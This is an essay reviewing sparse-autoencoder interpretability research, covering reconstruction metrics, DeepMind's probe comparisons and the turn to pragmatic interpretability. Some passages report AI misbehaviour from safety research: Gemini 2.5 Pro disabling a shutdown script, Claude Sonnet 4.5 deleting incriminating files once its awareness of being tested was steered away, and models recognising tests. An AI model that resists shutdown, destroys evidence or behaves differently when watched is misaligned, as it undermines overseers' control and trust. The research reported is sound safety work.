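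With his October predictions, Casper also set a higher standard than he had in May. He now ranked research in five tiers: speculation, basic science, toy demonstrations, useful engineering, and a net benefit to safety. A tool could qualify as useful engineering by competing with other methods or by doing something they couldn't. His best example was a 2023 study by Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to expert players. He thought no work had reached the top tier, and wrote that he had only recently come to appreciate how much that tier mattered. A tool that helps engineers might also help them build more capable AI, so usefulness would not be enough. Although this made his test harder, he announced the change and gave his reasons at a time when he expected good results.

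The market on the original ten items already had a fixed deadline and someone other than Casper to judge the outcome. On Manifold, a site where people bet with play money, users bet on whether researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the ten by 26 May 2025. The model they used had to be roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet, for example no more than 20 points below it on Arena, a site that ranks chatbots by users' votes. The first three items were already done, so researchers needed to achieve five of the remaining seven.

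Only 18 people traded, and the probability was 16% in an earlier snapshot of the market. After the deadline, the market's creator presumed the event hadn't happened, invited anyone who disagreed to explain why, and resolved the question as NO on 2 June 2025.

The NO outcome counts against Mowshowitz, who wrote in May 2024 that he expected most of the missing items within a year. It doesn't quite refute him, because the market settled only whether the total reached eight. Four of the seven missing items would have been most of them but would have brought the total only to seven. A NO is therefore consistent with researchers achieving anywhere from none to four of them.

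## Reconstruction scores as a measure of understanding

Casper wanted Anthropic to compare sparse autoencoders with rival methods on useful tasks. In 2024, papers about new kinds of autoencoder mostly compared them with other autoencoders, mainly on how accurately they could rebuild a model's activations from few latents. This measure comes directly from the objective researchers use to train autoencoders. The third case is how it came to stand for progress.

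### The training objective

An autoencoder has two parts. The encoder takes a list of activations, x, and computes a much longer list, f, with one number for each latent:

f = ReLU(Ex + b)

Here E is a table of numbers, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activations:

x̂ = Df + c

Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activity, adds up the results, and adds a constant list c. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make this quantity as small as possible:

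loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and their rebuilt versions. The second term is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity of the m latents. Researchers choose λ to set how heavily the penalty counts. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* that an autoencoder with no penalty could rebuild its input without separating the concepts in it.

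As a side effect, the penalty pushes a latent's activity below the value that gives the best reconstruction. Suppose the activation is the single number 1, there is one latent, and λ is 1. If the latent's activity is 1, the reconstruction is perfect and the loss is 0 + 1 = 1. If its activity is ½, the reconstruction is worse but the loss is only ¼ + ½ = ¾, so training moves the activity toward ½. Researchers call this shrinkage, and they spent much of 2024 trying to eliminate it.

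Neither term in the loss measures whether a person can understand a latent. Nobody knows how to write an equation for that, so researchers minimise something they can calculate and hope that the resulting latents are understandable.

### What 97% can hide

Researchers usually report two numbers for a finished autoencoder. L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when the rebuilt activations replace the originals:

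loss recovered = 1 − (loss with autoencoder − original loss) ÷ (loss with layer zeroed − original loss)

The losses in this formula are the language model's own prediction errors. Suppose a model's loss is normally 3.0, rises to 3.2 with the autoencoder inserted, and rises to 10.0 with the layer's activations all set to zero. The autoencoder adds 0.2 to the loss, while zeroing the layer adds 7.0. Since 0.2 is about 3% of 7.0, the loss recovered is about 97%.

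This high score depends heavily on the 10.0, the loss when the layer is zeroed. If zeroing the layer had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same autoencoder would have scored 90%. If it had raised the loss to 23.0, the score would have been 99%. In every case, the autoencoder raises the loss by 0.2. In the OpenAI paper *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) point out that zeroing the activations they studied damages the model so much that even a very poor reconstruction can score well.

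Whether a loss increase of 0.2 is large depends on how hard it is to improve a model by that much. Suppose each doubling of the computing power used in training lowers the loss by 0.1 for a model of this quality. With the autoencoder inserted, the model then predicts text about as well as one trained with two doublings fewer, or a quarter of the computing power, even though the score is 97%.

Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and it scored 98.2% on loss recovered. But with the autoencoder inserted, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute.

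This means that the missing 1.8% contained much of what separates a very good model from a weaker one, so someone looking for a rare or sophisticated flaw can't assume that it lies in the other 98.2%. GPT-4 didn't lose 90% of its abilities, though, since a model trained with a tenth of the computing power can still do a great deal.

### The contest of 2024

Researchers competed on reconstruction scores in three papers published within four months. In April 2024, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind addressed shrinkage in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*. Their design computes whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is, and applies the penalty only to the first computation. It reconstructed activations about as well as the older design with half as many active latents.

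In June, Gao and colleagues dropped the penalty. Their TopK autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents and sets the rest to zero. It beat the original design and was comparable to the Gated one. In July, *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, below which it stays at zero. JumpReLU matched or beat the TopK and Gated designs on Gemma 2 9B, a model Google had released openly.

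These improvements in reconstruction made little visible difference to how understandable the latents were. For *Jumping Ahead*, five people rated 405 latents without being told which design each came from, and they gave the three designs similar ratings. Automated ratings improved slightly. A small blind study in the April paper could not establish whether the new latents were easier or harder to interpret than the old ones.

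All three papers warned against relying too much on the score. The April paper conceded that its metrics "do not paint the full picture". *Jumping Ahead* described the science of evaluating autoencoders as "still in its infancy". Gao and colleagues wrote that the end goal was to find features useful for applications, and gave an extreme example of how the score could mislead. An autoencoder with unlimited latents, one for every possible list of activations, would rebuild everything perfectly with one active latent at a time, but nobody would learn anything from it.

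In May, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic wrote, under the heading "Inability to Evaluate", that their training objective was only a proxy for interpretability. They could study scientifically how to lower the loss, but it was unclear whether doing so was "really getting at the fundamental thing we care about". Their autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations with fewer than 300 active latents per token, but the team had no principled way to tell whether a different balance between error and sparsity would have been better.

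One response was to look for cases where the right answer is known. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues classed L0 and loss recovered as proxy metrics and studied models trained on chess game transcripts. The position of every piece is known, so they could check whether latents corresponded to about a thousand properties of the board.

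### Networks that have learned nothing

Reconstruction scores don't measure whether people can understand a latent, so many papers add an automated interpretability score. A language model reads some texts that activate a latent and writes a short description of what they have in common. A model then uses the description to predict which texts in a test set activate the latent, and the score is the accuracy of its predictions. In an older version, the model predicts how strongly each word activates the latent, and the score is based on comparing those predictions with the real values.

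These scores can be too high. Gao and colleagues cite an example from earlier research in which a feature responded to the end of phrases like "don't stop" and "can't stop". A description that covered every use of "stop" still got a high score.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested the scores on randomized and untrained versions of open language models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 6.9 billion adjustable numbers. In one version of each model, they replaced all these numbers with random ones. In another, they kept only the learned numbers that represent each token at the model's input and output, and randomized the rest. The third version was the model as it was before training.

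They also created a control on which the method ought to fail by giving every token in the trained model a new random representation each time it appeared, so that no latent could reliably respond to a particular word. They trained autoencoders on all these versions, sampled 100 latents from each, and had a large open model describe and test them.

In the largest model tested, the automated interpretability scores for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. On several reconstruction measures, the randomised networks were also closer to the trained model than to the control. Loss recovered couldn't be compared this way, because a random network predicts text terribly with or without an autoencoder. In the smallest models, the random networks got relatively low interpretability scores. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that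 such scores differed between a trained one-layer model and a random one.

Latents from randomised networks tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract concepts. A latent for the word "bridge" and a latent for a subtle idea can get the same score if both are easy to describe. So a high average score is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

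An earlier version of Heap and colleagues' study was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to fault the metrics, and they explicitly reject the claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. Before that, they tested ordinary autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. They created 3,200 features as random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 present at a time. They gave each autoencoder exactly 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which is more help than researchers get with a real model.

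When some features were far more common than others, as in real models, all four autoencoder designs had about the same reconstruction score, explaining about 71% of the variance. But three of them found only 7–9% of the true features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, found 43%.

They then trained autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B, a smaller Google model, and compared them with baselines that had random parts. The main results were close. The baselines scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders. On a test of how well a single latent identifies a labelled concept, the baselines scored 0.69 against 0.72. On a test of editing facts, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while it still says that Parisians speak French, they scored 0.73 against 0.72.

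The "random" baseline that came closest on reconstruction, interpretability and editing could still learn a great deal. Each latent's direction started at random, and training could move it as long as its cosine similarity with the starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) Within that limit, a direction can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target perpendicular to its starting point, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

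Reconstruction was much worse when the researchers froze the directions completely. For JumpReLU autoencoders with 160 active latents, the explained variance was 0.85 with full training, 0.79 with the loose limit, and 0.58 with frozen directions. In another design, freezing the directions lowered the editing score from over 0.7 to about 0.6. Only the scores on the test with labelled concepts barely changed. At one setting, frozen and fully trained autoencoders both scored 0.70. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance.

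The Gemma experiments are therefore strong evidence against the labelled-concept test, but weaker evidence against reconstruction, which did distinguish learned directions from truly random ones. The experiments on artificial data are stronger evidence against reconstruction, because there the researchers could count the features the autoencoders had missed. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves.

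### Whether better scores bring better results

An imperfect proxy can still be useful if improving it tends to improve what people want. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs. It measured each one in eight ways, including reconstruction, automated interpretability, and how well it separated concepts.

Reconstruction scores partly predicted how well a design did on other measures. The original 2023 design had the worst score for loss recovered, and also did worse than the newer designs on most of the other measures. Among the newer designs, reconstruction predicted the other results much less well. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts in nested groups, rebuilt activations slightly less well than the best designs at reconstruction but came first on five of the eight measures.

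Larger autoencoders generally had better reconstruction and interpretability scores, but most designs became worse at isolating concepts as they grew. One reason is feature absorption. For example, a latent for "starts with S" may respond to 95% of the words that start with S but not to an arbitrary 5%, because narrower latents respond to those words instead. A safety monitor built on such a latent would have gaps that its makers didn't know about and couldn't detect from a low reconstruction error.

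Some of this evidence has since weakened. David Chanin, who had worked on SAEBench, audited six of its measures a year later and concluded in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) that two of them should not be used at all. Both were meant to test whether latents separate concepts, but at some settings their scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. Matryoshka had come first on both measures. It had also led on three others, so SAEBench's main conclusion still stands, but with less support.

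People also hope that understandable latents will be more useful. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and gave each an automated interpretability score and a steering score. To measure steering, they turned up a latent while the language model answered, and used another model to judge whether the answer expressed the intended concept, followed the instructions and read fluently.

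The researchers ranked the autoencoders by interpretability and by steering performance, then compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair, and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the autoencoder with the higher interpretability score also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest autoencoders. When the researchers selected the latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions, steering improved by about half and the correlation with interpretability disappeared.

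A latent that is poor for steering could still be good for other uses, such as detecting a concept. But researchers hoped that better reconstruction would make latents clearer, and that clearer latents would be more useful. The human ratings in *Jumping Ahead* give little support to the first hope, and Wang and colleagues found only modest support for the second.

### In defence of the score

Heap and colleagues themselves suggest a benign explanation for the results on random networks. Language is sparse to begin with, since most concepts are absent from most sentences. Suppose a layer's input is Dz, where z is a list of concepts, mostly zeros, and D turns each concept into a direction. A random layer that multiplies its input by W produces WDz. The directions have changed, but the same few concepts are present, and an autoencoder may be able to find them. If it does, it is correctly describing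 the text that passed through the network.

Heap and colleagues found some support for this in small experiments, which also suggested that random networks can make their inputs sparser. They left open which effect explains their main result. They also mention earlier work on chess in which autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. This defends autoencoders well but the scores less well, because a measure of what a model has learned must separate that from the structure of the model's input.

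A better argument for the reconstruction score is that understanding requires good reconstruction, even if it isn't enough. If a model gets much worse when the rebuilt activations replace the originals, the autoencoder has left out something the model uses, so it can't provide a complete account of that layer. SAEBench takes this view, calling the trade-off between error and sparsity "necessary but not sufficient". The requirement is much harder to meet when the score is converted into training compute than when it is reported as loss recovered.

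The score is also precise. Chanin found that no other measure in his audit distinguished autoencoders as clearly or as consistently as plain squared error. When he compared four very similar autoencoders, the other measures produced rankings that were almost unrelated to each other. But he notes that a measure can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. These arguments justify using reconstruction to reject bad autoencoders, but not to choose the best of several good ones, which is how researchers mostly used it in 2024.

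### Stand-in or substitute

In October 2023, Anthropic promised "a path to breaking down complex neural networks into parts we can understand". Bricken and colleagues had set three conditions, and reconstruction bore only on the last, which was to account for a significant part of what the layer does. No team later said that a low reconstruction error would be enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all described the score as incomplete in the same papers that used it, months before Heap and colleagues published their study. None of them therefore moved a goalpost under the strict definition.

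Researchers changed where they put their effort. *Jumping Ahead* reported "state-of-the-art reconstruction fidelity" in its abstract and raised doubts about evaluation only in the discussion at the end. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues wrote that the trade-off between error and sparsity had "dominated" recent work, while results on interpretability were often inconclusive or secondary. After simple probes beat its autoencoders, Google DeepMind's team came to regret relying on this metric. The question of whether reconstruction measures understanding also applies to natural language autoencoders, a newer tool that researchers also train on reconstruction.

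The 2024 papers also never specified how good a reconstruction had to be before anyone could claim to understand a layer. They compared each new autoencoder with the last one, so there was always an improvement to report. Judged by the scores alone, progress was rapid that year, but people shown the latents found them about as easy to understand as before.

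## Google DeepMind's test against simple probes, and its change of aim

Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, at first mostly trying to improve their reconstruction scores. Nanda, who leads the team, later said he hadn't learned much in the first half of that year. The work became more productive once the team asked what it could do with the technique. The team published an answer in March 2025 in an informal update, *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues.

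The team had no known list of the model's concepts to check its latents against, so it reasoned from what people hope to do with autoencoders. If autoencoders will one day help with ambitious tasks, such as working out whether a model is only pretending to be aligned, they should already make something possible that is hard today. The team looked for a task that it could describe without mentioning interpretability, that other people cared about, and that seemed to suit autoencoders. It hoped the autoencoder would beat the baseline, but coming close while working in a clearly different way would also have been a good sign.

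The first step of this reasoning is its weak point, because some tools are useless until they are almost finished. Later that year, the team answered in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* that long-term progress generally breaks down into shorter steps, and that researchers take those steps faster when they get regular feedback. This is a judgement about how research usually goes, so a failed test would be evidence against autoencoders but could not rule them out.

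### A prediction about unfamiliar data

The task was to detect whether a user is asking for something harmful. The baseline was a dense linear probe, which can use every number in the model's activations at one layer. The test compared this baseline with a sparse probe, a classifier that uses only one or a few of the autoencoder's latents.

Smith and colleagues predicted that the sparse probe would do better on new kinds of data, though they did not expect it to win on data like its training examples. A classifier can score well in training by relying on an accidental pattern in the examples. In an early version of this experiment, only the harmless prompts contained questions, so a probe could separate the two groups partly by looking for question marks. That shortcut fails when someone phrases a harmful request as a question. The researchers expected a probe using a handful of latents,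 each representing a real concept, to rely less on such shortcuts.

To get new kinds of data, the researchers took the test prompts from different collections than the training prompts and changed how the prompts were disguised. They added jailbreaks, text meant to make a model ignore its safeguards, to some of the harmful prompts. The training examples used four jailbreaks, including one that told the model to act out the request as a character in a show, and the test used two others. The researchers also put harmful-looking text inside innocent requests. In training, the user might only ask how many words the text contained, while in the test the user asked the model to repeat the text in capitals or find synonyms for its key words.

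They used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kinds, and 3,850 of the new kinds. The model was Gemma 2 9B.

The team published its prediction together with the result, so outsiders cannot check that the prediction came first. But the result contradicted the prediction, so the team had little reason to invent it. The general standard was already public, because in October 2024 Nanda had opened his prediction market on whether autoencoders would beat baselines.

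### The dense probe wins

The researchers scored each probe by how often it ranked a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The dense probe scored 1.0 on the familiar data and about 0.999 on the new kinds.

Single latents generally did much worse and could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on new kinds of data, the opposite of what the team had predicted.

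The researchers had originally trained the autoencoders on ordinary text, without any of the chat model's own replies. They wondered whether this made the test unfair, so they trained the autoencoders further on chat data. This closed only about half of the gap.

The DeepMind team also trained a dense probe on the autoencoder's rebuilt activations instead of the originals. This lowered the probe's score by only about 0.002 on familiar data, but by 0.048 on the new kinds, or 0.039 after the extra training on chat. If these figures are on the same scale as the main results, the probe went from misranking about one pair in a thousand to about one in twenty. The autoencoder had discarded information that hardly mattered for the familiar data but did matter for the new kinds.

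The comparison was slightly uneven. The researchers had found the question-mark problem by inspecting autoencoder latents, and they then cleaned the data for both methods. Without that cleaning, the dense probe would presumably have relied on question marks too. The dense probe was also almost perfect, so no method could have beaten it by a visible margin.

Smith and colleagues also came to doubt their own prediction. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few basic concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would not isolate it. If it is such a combination, their autoencoders may have learned those concepts badly or missed some of them, though better training could help with that. The accidental patterns might also have latents of their own, which a sparse probe would pick up as easily as the real signal.

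People often start moving the goalposts by raising doubts about a test only after a failure. The team published doubts of this kind, but it still counted the result against autoencoders rather than declaring the test unfair and carrying on as before.

### A hundred and thirteen more tasks

One task is weak evidence, but Kantamneni and colleagues ran a much broader test at around the same time. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. They also used Gemma 2 9B, and repeated the main experiments on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The two studies are not fully independent, because Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

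Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether someone who already has five standard probing methods would gain anything by adding autoencoder probes. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation examples and measured it on fresh examples, once with autoencoder probes in the toolkit and once without. This guards against the common mistake of training probes on many autoencoders and reporting whichever gets the best final score, which will sometimes be the best only by luck.

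With plenty of clean data, an autoencoder probe did best on the validation examples for 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding these probes slightly lowered the average final score. The researchers had expected little benefit in such easy conditions, so they tried training sets that were very small, imbalanced or contained wrong labels. None of these produced a meaningful improvement. When the test data was of a different kind from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than an ordinary linear probe.

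A latent for mentions of living rooms detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English sentences, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. Someone who had read only the latent's label would have expected it to work in French too.

The study also shows how much the comparison depends on the baseline. Researchers at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes on one dataset, using each latent's strongest response anywhere in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When they tried the Anthropic method, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the baseline a good way to use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

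Autoencoders appeared to do best at finding faults in data. One latent seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, but its activations often didn't match the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the dataset's labels turned out to be wrong (25%, by a majority vote of three language models). On the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than an ordinary linear probe, although the probe could also be used to find such mistakes.

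Kantamneni and colleagues warned that probing is itself a proxy for usefulness. Even a list of the model's true features might give a probe only a small advantage. Their study is strong evidence about probing but weaker evidence about whether autoencoders find real concepts.

### What the team concluded

Smith and colleagues announced that the team would put less effort into basic research on autoencoders and explore other directions. They wrote that their own results would not have justified this on their own, and they also relied on Kantamneni and colleagues' study and on other researchers' failures to beat baselines at steering and at removing knowledge from models. (As *Methodological disaster zone* notes, another paper has since replied that autoencoders can beat baselines at steering.) They argued that if autoencoders were a big step forward, it should not be so hard to find convincing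 cases where they beat the alternatives.

The DeepMind team still expected autoencoders to help with exploring puzzling behaviour, and did not conclude that they are useless or that everyone should stop working on them. The team also admitted that it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from a fixable one. But it questioned the priority given to autoencoders, because the field had invested heavily in the hope that they would transform the rest of interpretability, and this now looked unlikely.

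The update also reported that a linear probe, which needs little compute, could detect harmful intent almost perfectly, even behind jailbreaks that were not in its training data. Judged by usefulness, this was a success for work on model internals, although it owed little to the method the team had spent a year developing.

### From reverse engineering to proxy tasks

On 1 December 2025, the team announced that it had switched from its older aim of full understanding, which it called reverse engineering, to working on particular safety problems. *A pragmatic vision* gave several reasons. Ambitious work, including the team's own, had progressed less than the team had hoped. Most existing techniques struggled with the behaviour that now mattered most, such as long chains of reasoning and the use of software tools. More capable models had also made new experiments possible, because they sometimes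 recognised that they were being tested or schemed, which earlier models did not do in any interesting way.

The team recommends choosing a proxy task on which success would convince you that you were closer to the goal. It thinks reconstruction error fails this test because nobody can say what they could do with a smaller error.

The team's rule of trying the simplest method first had worked when it investigated why Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted being shut down. The model was solving maths problems and would be switched off before it had finished unless it disabled the shutdown script, which it sometimes did. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They added a sentence to the prompt saying that shutdown took priority over everything else, and the model then always complied, so they did not need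 to look at its activations.

Other researchers, including some at Anthropic, were moving in the same direction. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda, with an estimated 30 to 60 full-time researchers.

### Steering a model that recognises tests

The team's main example was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which a steering vector raised measured misalignment from 0% to about 8%. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a more complicated experiment than this summary suggests.

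Anthropic wrote 100 scenarios that tempted Claude to do something wrong. In one, Claude worked for a company and had been secretly sharing the company's techniques with students. Claude learned from company emails that a scan might soon expose this, and that it could delete the evidence during a maintenance window without leaving a record. Claude normally refused to delete anything. Across the 100 scenarios it took no misaligned actions, and in over 80% of them it said that it might be in a test.

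The researchers then tried 14 directions that might represent this awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and four from pairs of prompts, such as one that described the assistant as being tested and one that described it as talking to a user. Subtracting any of the 14 made Claude mention tests less often. Some also led to misaligned actions, usually in 1–5% of scenarios and at most in 8–9%. When the researchers subtracted one of them, Claude did its routine work and then deleted the incriminating files.

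The 8% figure is the largest effect among 14 attempts on one set of scenarios. On a set about sabotaging research, misalignment rose from zero to a few per cent, and on one about financial crime it stayed at zero. Even with the largest effect, Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved in about 11% of the original scenarios without steering. Anthropic took this as a sign that the newer model was better aligned, and that awareness of tests explained only part of its perfect score.

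Steering might also cause misbehaviour instead of revealing it. Anthropic checked this by subtracting ten random autoencoder latents, which produced no misaligned actions, so not every strong disturbance has this effect. But a direction for "this is a test" might also contain something like "behave ethically", and Anthropic could not rule that out.

The team wrote in *A pragmatic vision* that autoencoders "did not beat steering" here, despite the field's enormous investment in them. That is true, but the experiment was a poor comparison. Autoencoder latents also supply directions for steering, so both methods were ways of finding a direction. Anthropic used different rules to set the strength of the autoencoder directions and the prompt-pair directions, so a difference in results might come from strength alone. In a second experiment, with longer conversations, a latent for "fake or suspicious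 content" was among the most effective directions.

Autoencoders had also contributed to the diagnosis. The researchers compared an early version of Claude with the final one and found that latents for fake and fictional content had become more active on the misalignment tests during training. This fits Nanda's view that autoencoders are better at suggesting hypotheses than at acting on known concepts. The fairest reading is that a method needing very few resources did about as well as one needing a great many, which still weakens the case for the more demanding method.

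Steering exposed a weakness in the tests but did not stop models from recognising them. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, though this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

### Lost ambition

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments to the kind of reasoning behind the change. He argued that asking in advance how research will be useful, and whether it will be useful within ten years, may steer people away from the most important discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. He distinguished engineering, which can reduce risk if things go well, from science that uncovers something fundamental about intelligence. Ngo had particular reason to regret the decline of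 ambitious interpretability, because it was one of only two areas of AI safety that seemed robustly good to him.

Rohin Shah, a co-author of the March update, replied that the vast majority of progress in the world comes from small improvements. Another participant agreed and thought partial measures could greatly reduce the risk, but did not expect anything to "solve" alignment. Ngo admitted that some of his wording had been too strong and that much of his comment was about other parts of the field. He and Shah still disagreed about whether engineering reliably makes things safer. Ngo thought it depended on luck and could easily backfire, while Shah thought its overall effect was clearly positive.

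Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, made a case similar to Ngo's with the story of Venetian glassmaking. In 1600, the glassmakers of Murano sold spectacles, which were extremely useful. A few years later, Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed Venice's senators distant ships. Then he pointed it at the sky, where he had no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a comparable chance to learn what thinking is, since researchers can inspect every calculation in a second kind of intelligence.

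A reader objected that Galileo was not idle, because he already hoped to shed light on the great scientific disputes of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised story is closer to the team's position, which also allows for curiosity that starts somewhere promising. However, people remember Newton, Darwin and Galileo because they succeeded. Their examples show that undirected research can produce breakthroughs, but not how often it produces nothing.

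The team conceded much of this. It thought basic science might well produce more of the biggest discoveries, reported that its members disagreed about how much of it to do, and wanted part of the field to continue with it. But it argued that many researchers already find such work more appealing than its value justifies, so the next researcher should probably do something more practical.

### A foreseeable outcome

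Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, was the critic who thanked Nanda for not pivoting quietly. He then called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of unsolved safety problems because of his doubts about it. He blamed its long dominance partly on the community's "genius worship culture", naming Olah as an example.

Hendrycks had stated his doubts years earlier, so he did not invent them after the results. But a general doubt is easier to get right than a specific forecast, and leaving a topic off a list does not predict which methods will fail or when. The team acknowledged that others had seen much of this first. It thanked several by name and credited Shah with having been right about many of its points well before the rest of the team. It also wrote that without testing autoencoders on tasks, it would have struggled to reach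 its conclusion about them with any confidence.

### One scoreboard or two

Yogesh's 2026 blog post *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* distinguishes two scores for interpretability work: whether researchers have learned something real about how a model works, and whether they have improved some result, such as the detection of deception. Pragmatic interpretability is supposed to pursue both, but Yogesh argues that in practice the second score displaces the first because it is easier to read. Work on internals is slow and expensive, and it survives only if it outperforms methods that never look inside the model. The post concludes that researchers should commit either to understanding the model or to improving the result.

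The steering case partly supports this complaint. It succeeded on the second score, but Anthropic said that it did not yet understand how the effect worked. Anyone who counted only the change in measured misalignment would see no reason to investigate further.

The team had answered a version of this objection in advance. A proxy task can measure understanding if researchers use their explanation to make a prediction that could turn out to be wrong. For example, they might predict which small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The investigation of Gemini's resistance to shutdown worked this way. This is a good answer for researchers who choose such tasks, but the team's method does not require them to. If they choose tasks that a method can pass without any explanation, the problem Yogesh describes remains.

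### Choosing the task afterwards

The team distinguishes focused projects, which begin with a proxy task, from exploratory ones, which begin with curiosity. It suggests that explorers stop after a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and look for a task that confirms what they have found. They need not have predicted the task, which can be "post-hoc fit to your insights". Failing to find one after a real effort is a bad sign, and they should usually move on.

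This advice comes close to letting researchers choose the test after seeing the results. Suppose a discovery is worthless but has a 10% chance of appearing to help on any given task. A researcher who tries ten independent tasks then has a 65% chance of at least one apparent success (1 − 0.9¹⁰). In Kantamneni and colleagues' study, autoencoder probes beat the weaker baseline on about a fifth of the datasets, so someone free to choose a dataset afterwards could have reported a win without falsifying anything.

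But it is hard to set a test for exploratory work in advance, because researchers don't yet know what they will discover. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic ran the steering experiments, told Nanda's team that he finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. So the main success in *A pragmatic vision* came from researchers who work largely by exploring.

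Researchers need to choose the task before they see how their idea performs on it. If they explore for two weeks, write down a prediction and then run the experiment, the result can still prove them wrong. The team's simplest example of a proxy task follows this order, since it is a prediction that a certain intervention will have a certain effect.

A task that researchers choose late can also be convincing if they did not use it in their search. The team cites its work on latents that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or thing. Steering with these latents changed whether the model said it did not know an answer. Many directions could have that effect, so this alone would prove little, but the team found the result interesting because its search for the latents had not involved refusing to answer. However, *A pragmatic vision* does not require researchers to report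 how many tasks they tried, and without that number readers cannot tell a confirmed discovery from a lucky one.

### Whether an announced change counts

| | Standard beforehand | Result | Standard afterwards | Announced, with reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoders | Sparse probes should do better on new kinds of data | They did worse | Lower priority, but still useful for exploration | Yes (March 2025) |
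| The team's aim | Near-complete reverse engineering, with no date or threshold | Partial progress, with the goal still far out of reach | Useful results on proxy tasks | Yes (December 2025) |

Under the strict definition, the team did not move a goalpost in either case, but it also did not meet its old goal. The team said that in a strictly technical sense it was giving up on complete reverse engineering, though not on making AI safe. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead".

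The team gave most of its reasons after disappointing results, when people have a motive to prefer an easier target. In the team's favour, the demand that a method should beat simple baselines on a real task was public before the March results, and it made the team's own work look worse. The new standard is easier in that it requires much less understanding, but researchers can fail it in a way they could not when the goal was to improve reconstruction scores.

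Besides changing its own standard, the team wrote that ambitious reverse engineering should also be judged by its results on tasks. The proposal is reasonable, but researchers with the older aim have not agreed to it. Gao published his defence of that aim four days later. If his work produces no useful tools for several years, it will have failed by Nanda's standard but not yet by his own.

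## Auditing games with deliberately flawed models

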